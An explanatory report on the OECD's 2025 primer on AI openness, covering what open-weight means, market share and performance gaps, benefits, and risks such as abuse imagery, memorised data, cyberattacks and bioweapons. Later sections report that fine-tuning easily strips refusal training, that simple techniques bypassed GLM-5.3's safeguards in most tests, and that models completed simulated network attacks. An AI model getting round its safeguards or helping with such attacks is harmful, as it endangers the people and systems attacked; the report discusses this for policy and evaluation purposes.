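# The OECD's 2025 primer on AI openness and the trade-offs of releasing model weights

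## What is the OECD primer, and what does it mean by an "open" AI model?

The OECD's *AI Openness: A Primer for Policymakers* (2025) is about a choice every developer of a large AI model faces, whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone can download published weights and run the model on their own machines, while a developer that keeps them private can let outsiders use the model through a service or not at all. The primer explains which parts of an AI model can be open or closed, measures the supply of models with public weights, lists the benefits and risks of publishing weights, and proposes a way to compare those benefits and risks. The OECD says the primer is meant to support policy discussions on how to balance openness with responsible governance.

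The primer is an analytical paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries that produces economic statistics, policy analysis and some common standards. The paper is not legally binding, unlike Decisions of the OECD Council, which the OECD lists as binding on every member that does not abstain. It proposes no law, and its most direct advice is that developers "should carefully weigh the decision to release model weights".

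### Authorship and drafting

The primer began in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024. In July 2024 the OECD joined its AI work to that of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative launched in 2020 by fifteen founding members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The combined GPAI took over the paper, discussed it in December 2024, and approved it by written procedure on 25 June 2025. By the OECD's count, GPAI then had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. China, where several of the best-known developers of open-weight models are based, is not a member.

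The OECD published the primer on 14 August 2025, according to its media planner (OECD, 2025). The text mentions GPT-OSS, a family of models that OpenAI announced only that month, so the OECD's staff must have kept updating it after the approval. Other passages are dated. For instance, the examples of models that developers have loosely marketed as "open source" are LLaMA, Llama 2, Dolly and StableLM, all from 2023.

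Karine Perset, Luis Aranda and Guillermo Hernández of the OECD led the drafting of the primer. Elizabeth Seger, whom the acknowledgements place at Oxford University, wrote an earlier version. In 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing models had so far done substantial net good, but that the risks of some highly capable models in the near future, such as help with building biological weapons, might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They advised developers to hold such models back, at least at first, and governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

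Much of the primer's first chapter follows that paper closely, in places almost sentence for sentence. But the OECD did not adopt the paper's conclusion, and the primer does not name any class of model that developers should withhold.

### What a model consists of

The primer deals with foundation models, which are machine-learning models that people can adapt to many different tasks. A model's architecture is the code that defines the structure of its network, including the number of layers, how they connect, and the inputs and outputs. The weights are the numerical values within that structure. Training code repeatedly passes training data through the network and adjusts the weights until the model does better at its task. Inference code then loads the finished weights and runs the model, for example to answer a question or generate a picture from a description. The documentation includes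 technical reports, test results, a "model card" on the model's uses and limits, and a "data card" on the contents of the training data.

The weights of GPT-J, a language model from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, are, for example, a single download of 24.3 gigabytes, while its configuration file is 826 bytes, according to the file list on EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* page. The model card, *GPT-J 6B*, lists 6,053,381,344 weights, or about four bytes each.

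Policy debates focus mostly on weights because someone who has them and the architecture needs only inference code to use the model. The OECD points out that a competent developer can write that code, or have ChatGPT write it. It need not match the original. Using a model is much harder for someone who has all the code but no weights, because they must train it from scratch. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million.

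Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also fine-tune it unobserved. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. For example, a company may fine-tune a general model on legal documents, or someone may fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

When users access a model through an API (application programming interface), their requests go to computers that the developer or a partner controls. The model runs there, and users receive only its output. Some developers also offer fine-tuning this way, but they can inspect the data customers submit, filter requests, or close accounts.

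### Why "open source" is a poor fit

The term "open source" comes from software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains a definition with ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no limits on who may use the program or for what. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can study, change and rebuild the program.

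The OECD calls the term "open-source AI" a misleading legacy, for two reasons. First, source code consists of instructions, while weights result from training on data, so a file of weights is not source code under any licence. Second, a developer can publish or withhold each part of a model separately, so the term doesn't tell people what they can download. For the first LLaMA model in 2023, for example, Meta published code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, until someone leaked them a week later. Even "source code" is ambiguous, since it may mean the training code, the inference code or both.

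White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, observe that developers commonly release weights under software licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, although weights are data and most such licences do not mention data. They recommend open-data licences instead. They think the current practice leaves a legal grey area, untested in court, and that a developer might try to demand royalties once many people depend on its model.

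The Open Source Initiative accepts most of these premises and still keeps the term. Its software definition asks for source code because that is the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation explains that it put the same question to AI developers: what would you need in order to modify an AI system? The answer became a longer list. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system comes with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and with three things that make those freedoms usable:

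- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.

The same holds for anyone who advertises only "open source weights": the data information and the code must come with them.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, defines two terms through its AI branch, LF AI & Data. An "open source AI model" includes the architecture, the weights and information about the training data, under licences that let any recipient use, change, distribute and sell them without restriction. It does not have to include the training code. An "open science AI model" also includes the training data and everything else needed to reproduce a similar model. The OSI's definition falls between the two because it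 requires the training code but not every dataset.

The primer quotes both organisations but wrongly calls the OSI's text a draft, citing version 0.0.9 as consulted on 21 January 2025. The Open Source Initiative (2024) had already released version 1.0, its "first stable version", on 28 October 2024, eight months before GPAI approved the paper.

The primer also says that the Linux Foundation's definition, "unlike the OSI draft, entails sharing information about the underlying components". This was wrong even for the drafts. Draft 0.0.8 of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition already required data information and source code. In the OSI's forum thread on draft 0.0.9, the version the OECD cites, one participant quoted the data clause and complained that it was too weak. The OECD's quotation from the draft stops just before the list of required components, which may explain the mistake.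 A policymaker who relied on the primer here would think the OSI's definition was less demanding than the Linux Foundation's, when it is more demanding.

The main dispute over the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI is about training data. The definition requires developers to share whatever data they legally can and describe the rest in detail. Some people in the open-source community think this is too lenient, because nobody can fully study or reproduce a model without all its training data. The OSI replies that the law often lets developers train on data they can't share, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

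Few well-known models meet the OSI's definition. When volunteers tested models against it, five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. The OSI stresses that these were trial results, not certifications.

### From closed to fully open

The OECD describes a spectrum of release rather than a yes-or-no label. At one end, DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model completely private. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were available through APIs. The next step is "gated" downloads, where the developer chooses who gets access, followed by "non-gated" downloads, where anyone can download some components, usually including the weights. At the other end, the developer publishes everything. The scale comes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman.

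A position on a scale from closed to open does not show which parts of a release are missing, so the primer uses the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. In the framework, White and colleagues divide a model release into 17 components and check whether the developer has published each one ("completeness") and whether it has an open licence ("openness"). Fifteen of the components determine which of three classes a release belongs to. The other two, sample outputs and metadata, are optional.

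| Class | What the release contains | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Using, studying, adapting and redistributing the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III plus training, inference and evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries | Testing the developer's claims, debugging and improving the model |
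| I, Open Science | Class II plus training datasets, data-preparation code, a full research paper, weights saved at intermediate stages | Following the whole course of training and trying to reproduce it |

The primer summarizes Class II as including code "plus key datasets", a phrase that also appears in LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*. This needs correcting, because the framework itself includes only evaluation datasets in Class II and adds training data at Class I. The difference matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know whether a model learned from private or copyrighted material.

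The three classes also do not correspond to ranges on the OECD's spectrum. White and colleagues warn against reading their scheme as a gradient of openness. Under their rules, a component is either open or not, and restrictive terms on the weights exclude a release from every class, whatever else the developer has published. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, counts as open on Solaiman's scale but only as "source-available" in White and colleagues' framework, because its licence forbids certain uses.

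### Four models compared

To illustrate these distinctions, the table shows what an outsider can do with each of four models the primer mentions.

| Model | Run | Modify | Inspect | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Only through a service, on the provider's terms | Only by fine-tuning that the provider offers and can monitor | Outputs only | No |
| Llama 2 | On one's own hardware, within the licence | Yes, within the licence | Weights and architecture, but not the training data | No |
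| DeepSeek-R1 | On one's own hardware, for any purpose | Yes | Weights, architecture and a paper on methods, but not the training data | No |
| GPT-J | On one's own hardware, for any purpose | Yes | Weights, code and training data | In principle, given enough computing power |

With GPT-4, OpenAI decides who uses the model and how, and an outside researcher can only send in questions and study the answers.

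Meta put the weights of Llama 2 online in July 2023 and called the model open source. According to Seger and colleagues, its licence bars developers with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and bars everyone from using its outputs to train other large language models. The OSI publicly objected to the label. A start-up or a university can still download Llama 2, run it offline, fine-tune it and examine its weights.

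DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little beyond attribution. DeepSeek explicitly allows people to use the model's outputs for fine-tuning and for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Llama 2's licence forbids these uses. DeepSeek is much less open about how it made the model. The European OSAI Index, which grades models part by part, lists a paper on R1's techniques but no information on the data from either stage of training, and no datasheet. R1 therefore appears not to meet even Class III of the Model Openness Framework, which requires a data card, and it lacks the data information that the OSI requires.

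A user who is allowed to run R1 may still lack the hardware to do so. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page lists 671 billion parameters for the model, about 110 times as many as GPT-J. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 671 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. DeepSeek published six smaller distilled models alongside R1 that need much less memory.

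GPT-J is the OECD's example of a fully open model. EleutherAI released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and trained the model with public code on the Pile, a text collection it also made public. An outsider can search the training text for the source of an odd answer, or retrain the model without some of the data. Neither is possible with R1 or Llama 2. GPT-J is also far smaller than R1, so retraining it costs less.

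### What the primer covers

The OECD describes all these degrees of openness but studies only one dividing line. It calls a foundation model "open-weight" if at least its trained weights are available for public download. It also limits its analysis to generative models, which produce text, images or sound, and so excludes foundation models such as Google's BERT that sort and label their input. The OECD says it chose this limit because of the wishes of national delegations, the effort of collecting data and the prominence of generative models in current policy debates. It acknowledges that narrower tools can also be dangerous, citing researchers who showed that drug-discovery software could help design biochemical weapons.

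Licensing is also outside the primer's scope. The OECD calls it a critical factor but considers its legal complexity, which varies by jurisdiction, impractical to cover in a short paper. As a result, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 fall into the same class, and so does GPT-J, because the definition includes the words "at least".

This simplification matters little for studying misuse. Seger and colleagues had also set licences aside, arguing that breaches are hard to trace once a model can be downloaded and that terms of use will not deter someone planning serious harm. The simplification matters more for studying benefits. A company may train its own model on R1's outputs but not on Llama 2's, and a researcher who needs to see the training data can work with GPT-J but not with the other two.

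## How widespread are open-weight models, and what are their benefits?

No public register of AI models exists, so the OECD estimated the supply of open-weight models from what cloud companies sell. It used AI Knowledge on Demand (AIKoD), its own experimental database of generative models that customers can use through an API.

### How AIKoD counts models

The OECD collects the data by scraping cloud providers' public websites for the list price of each model on sale, according to its methods note, *AIKoD data*. For past months, its staff used old copies of the pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A developer trains a model and a provider hosts it for customers, though some companies, such as Google, do both. In May 2025 the database covered 51 providers in 11 countries, selling models from developers in 14 countries.

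The OECD counts a model as open-weight if its developer labels it that way or if it can be downloaded from a platform such as Hugging Face or Ollama. It also counts models that another company sells with no sign of a partnership with the developer, since that company presumably downloaded the weights. Staff check unclear cases by hand, such as Anthropic's closed models, which Amazon and Google sell under distribution agreements.

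What counts as one model is less clear. The primer separates models by family, variant and version. The methods note adds the date of the last update, the number of parameters and the amount of text the model can process at once. With these additions, two sizes of Llama 3 count as two models. Counting sizes separately would raise the open-weight share if developers who publish weights tend to offer more sizes than those who don't.

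The database excludes versions that other developers have fine-tuned and models that organisations run only on their own premises. The OECD warns that it may also undercount new providers and countries where access is restricted, such as China. For comparison, Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, many of them modified copies of others.

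### What the OECD found

In April 2025, about 55% of the models in AIKoD were open-weight. Developers in the United States had produced the most, followed by those in China and France. Text-to-text models, including coding assistants, made up 78% of all models for sale, and image generators made up 18%.

The United States also had over half of the providers. After American companies, those based in the Netherlands and Singapore offered the most open-weight models, which the OECD attributes to the two countries' advanced cloud capabilities. The data cannot establish this, because the OECD assigns each provider to the country of its headquarters, regardless of where its computers are. The ten countries outside the United States had at most 25 providers between them, so one or two companies offering many models could put a country near the top.

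The OECD measured the quality of text-to-text models with an index of standard tests. These included MMLU, a set of questions on academic subjects, GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and Arena ratings, for which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The methods note adds LiveBench, as a measure of novel tasks, and gives the index as a weighted sum:

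quality = w₁ × school-level score + w₂ × graduate-level score + w₃ × preference score + w₄ × novel-task score

The note does not state the weights w₁ to w₄. By this measure, the average quality of open-weight models rose quickly from early 2024.

The OECD's average counts each provider's offering separately, so a model that ten providers sell counts ten times. If 16 providers sell a model that scores 0.8 and one sells a model that scores 0.5, the OECD's average would be 0.78, although the average of the two models is 0.65. Part of any rise in the OECD's average may therefore come from more companies hosting the same good models. The OECD's chart also leaves out closed models, so it does not show whether open-weight models were catching up with them.

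### Models on sale and models in use

The OECD writes in its executive summary that open-weight models make up "over half of the market". This is true only of the number of models on sale. The AIKoD data include no sales figures, so a model with no customers counts as much as one with millions.

The figures for use were very different at the time. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many model providers. From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) and accounted for about 4% of the revenue. OpenRouter itself accounted for just under 1% of the total market. Nagle and Yue think its customers are probably keener on open models than most, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. But neither OpenRouter's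 data nor AIKoD's include people who run models on their own machines.

Open models' share of use on OpenRouter has since grown sharply. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there by tokens had open weights, seven of them from Chinese developers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, promotes open-source AI. The investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1%. Open models' share of revenue is probably lower, since they tend to cost less per token.

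The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 453 active text-to-text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47 and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The brief counts open and closed models together, so it does not update the 55% figure.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

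The most recent general comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also calculated how far behind several models were on the day their weights came out:

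| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The true lag may be longer, because closed developers may have had private models at these levels earlier.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities, up from its earlier estimate of three. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open developers catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but about five to six months to match the closed models that began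 the current era of AI agents.

Both findings can be true because Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open developers needed to reach a fixed starting point, while Epoch AI measured the distance to a moving frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sped up their releases, from a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era to one every 51 days in the agent era.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would close on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's 93-day gap, measured on the day of the forecast, supports his doubts. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

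### The primer's eleven benefits

The OECD lists eleven benefits of releasing weights. Four depend on outsiders being able to inspect and test a model: independent evaluation, better digital security, prevention of harmful behaviour, and research on alignment and explainability. Alignment researchers try to make models act as their users or developers want, and explainability researchers try to work out how models produce their answers. Some of this work requires researchers to change a model's parameters directly, which they cannot do through an ordinary API. Security teams can also rehearse attacks with the same models that attackers might use.

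Cloutier and colleagues' comparison is an example of outside testing. In 2026, they ran open models as old as 2023's Llama 2, using the software versions, hardware and settings from when each model was released. For closed models, they had to use whatever versions the developers still offered.

The OECD also mentions training data as something outsiders can audit, although an open-weight release need not include any. When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

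Building on an existing model instead of training a new one has four more benefits: faster innovation, lower development costs, a larger pool of skilled people, and wider adoption and choice. For example, Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report. The contributor justified the choice by arguing that sovereignty means owning the layer that adapts the model, which a country can do without paying to train one from scratch.

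Published weights also let rival companies host the same model and compete on price. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 providers but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones on average, weighted by use. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. This assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that trust, the cost of switching or wariness of foreign models may also explain why people kept paying more. Much of the $24.8 billion may therefore not be a real saving.

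Because people can use an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer, they can apply it to sensitive data and run it on their own devices. A hospital could analyse patient records on its own servers. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. That tool may not be a generative model of the kind the OECD studied, but it shows why offline use matters.

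Finally, open models let more people influence how AI develops. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This gives people outside the large companies a say in how a model is made. They have much less say when they download a company's finished weights, because the company has already chosen the training data and the model's default behaviour. The OECD's 2026 brief finds that the United States and China develop the overwhelming majority of leading models. It says open-source development lowers entry costs and puts pressure on prices, but can also draw users into ecosystems that favour a few companies.

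### What users need besides the weights

The OECD adds that a lack of computing power, data or talent may limit all these benefits. Computing costs depend heavily on the size of the model. Running Moonshot's Kimi-K2 at full precision on Google's cloud would cost about $29,000 a month, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*. Storing the weights with fewer digits can cut this to about $6,500, and many mid-sized models cost about $500. Smaller hardware also limits users to weaker models. By Mozilla's count, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) scores 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index.

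In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, the most common challenge with open models was infrastructure or computing costs, which 27% named. Security, maintenance and complicated deployment followed, while 17% said performance was not good enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product or service. Mozilla attributes this to poor tools rather than weak models.

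### The OECD's 2026 paper for the G7

The OECD examined the benefits again in May 2026 in *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper that France had requested for its G7 presidency. The paper covers economic effects, innovation and national AI industries. It defines openness more broadly than the primer's term "open-weight", including access to datasets, safety tools and computing resources. It leaves risks for future research, so it cannot show whether openness does more good than harm. G7 ministers nevertheless cited it in their statement on AI openness.

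The OECD found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at a much lower price, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Nagle and Yue had reported almost the same figure, 89.6%, for GPQA. In their data, the figure varied widely by test, from 83% on a coding test to 97% on Arena ratings. An open model that reaches 90% of a closed model's performance may be able to do less than 90% of the work, because the tasks it fails may include the hardest and most valuable ones.

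The OECD found that closed models in the cloud are cheaper for small workloads because they are easy to set up and need little initial investment. At large scale, organisations can save substantially by running open models on their own or rented processors, according to a summary by UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian research-information institute.

In November 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If three-quarters of the tokens are input, as the OECD assumes when it compares prices, the average is about $3.44 per million. A company that pays $6,500 a month to run Kimi-K2 would therefore need to process roughly 1.9 billion tokens a month to break even with GPT-5, excluding staff costs.

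Small users can avoid the fixed cost and still get the lower price by buying access to an open model from a hosting company. But they lose the privacy of keeping their data on their own machines.

The OECD also found a positive, statistically significant relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth across 33 countries. It measured this activity by contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship, but it does not show what causes the relationship. Growing economies may employ more programmers, who then contribute more code. Good universities or high research spending could also raise both growth and contributions.

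GitHub contributions are a particularly poor measure of the effects of releasing weights. Companies produce most open models and share them on Hugging Face, while individuals and communities use GitHub to develop tools and infrastructure, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). Many of those tools also work with closed models, so a country could score highly without releasing a single model. An equally serious problem is that firms can benefit from weights published abroad without contributing any code. Even if open-source software does cause growth, that would not show how much published weights add. A better test would compare similar firms before and after a major release that only some of them could use.

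## What are the risks, and how does the primer weigh them against the benefits?

The privacy and freedom that make open weights useful to hospitals and researchers also help people who want to cause harm.

### What changes when a developer publishes weights

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back. It can delete the download page, but copies will remain on other people's machines, and anyone who has one can upload it again. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can shut it down as soon as it discovers a serious problem.

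The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and it can't make them install a fix. The OECD notes that companies building on an open-weight model may skip an update because they lack the skills or money, or because they want to keep something the update would remove.

Safeguards become easier to remove, too. Some of them, such as filters and account bans, sit outside the model, so people who run it themselves can simply leave them out. Developers train others into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says such training is often easy to reverse, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

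Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can still monitor their customers. But someone planning a crime can avoid those companies.

The OECD also warns that publishing one model can expose others, because researchers have used open-weight models to develop attacks on safeguards that also worked against closed models. It adds that as people connect models to outside tools and let them act as agents, it may become harder to tell who is responsible for what an agent does.

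### Sexual abuse imagery

The OECD says publishing the weights of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant rise in child sexual abuse material and in sexual images of people who did not consent. Its source is *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023), by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff of the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn. In a sample of online communities that share abuse material, photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the files. But the share had grown steadily since August 2022, when Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights.

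The timing supports the OECD's claim, as does the fact that a company running an image generator as a service can block requests and check the results. The sample isn't enough to estimate how many images people would have made with other tools. Even so, the evidence is stronger than for most of the other risks the OECD describes, because it concerns harm that was already happening.

Openness also helped researchers here. In a separate 2023 study, Thiel searched LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and found more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of linking to abuse material. Outsiders could not have searched the dataset if it had been private.

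### Private and copyrighted training data

Models memorise some of their training text, and the OECD warns that people with the weights can extract it more easily. They may recover personal details or work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

On copyright, the OECD cites *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The models had memorised far less of most books tested.

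Someone who wants to read Harry Potter has much easier ways to get it, so the added risk of piracy is small. The legal risk to developers may be larger, because if the weights contain much of a book, a court might decide that a developer who publishes them is distributing copies. The test required the model's exact probabilities, which closed services often hide, so open weights make it easier for authors to find out whether a model has memorised their work.

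### Cyberattacks

The OECD said open weights could help both cyberattackers and defenders, but that using them often requires complex infrastructure that many cannot afford. It expected small models to help criminals with phishing, background research and routine programming. It also reported an argument that publishing weights may favour attackers, who can exploit a flaw quickly while defenders need time to fix it.

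Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of them trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its testers used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that usually take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
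- **A simulated attack.** They had models attack an imitation company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no one defending them, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

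The OECD's point about cost now looks weak. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can pay a hosting company instead of buying expensive hardware, though the host could notice what the attacker is doing.

AISI's figures do not include two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

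### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.

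Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help and that its release significantly increased what malicious users could do. They also said it could help defenders.

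Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if people distrust open ones. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, points out this financial motive but thinks the warning is right. Several testers without that motive also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

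The 3 out of 13 figure is also a reason for caution about the threat. An exploit is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 seems closer to the best closed models at writing exploits than at carrying out whole attacks. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Blanco also reports a reply to Anthropic from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

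### Biological and chemical weapons

The OECD calls biological and chemical misuse speculative and the evidence inconclusive. In one of the two works it cites, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation asked small teams to plan an attack in a role-playing exercise. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. But with only about a dozen teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested planning on paper, with models from 2023.

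The second work, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) by Peppin and colleagues, reviewed research on whether language models or specialised biology tools increase biological risk. It found that the studies were early-stage and often speculative, and that existing models posed no immediate risk.

Later evidence is mixed. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In May 2025, three months before the OECD published its primer, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

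But knowing the answers is different from succeeding in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners tried a series of laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

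This is better evidence than the OECD had, and it supports the word "inconclusive", but it is already old. Open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025, and the best closed models are further ahead still, so a new trial might have a different result.

Open-weight models also refuse fewer requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If models do start to give substantial help with weapons, these refusals would do little to limit it.

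### Can developers build in lasting safeguards?

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text after filtering out material relevant to biological weapons. These models did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

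Filtering has two important limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering does not stop a person who already has the right documents. The method is also best suited to narrow fields of knowledge. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, as the OECD observes, so a developer could hardly filter it out and still have a good coding model.

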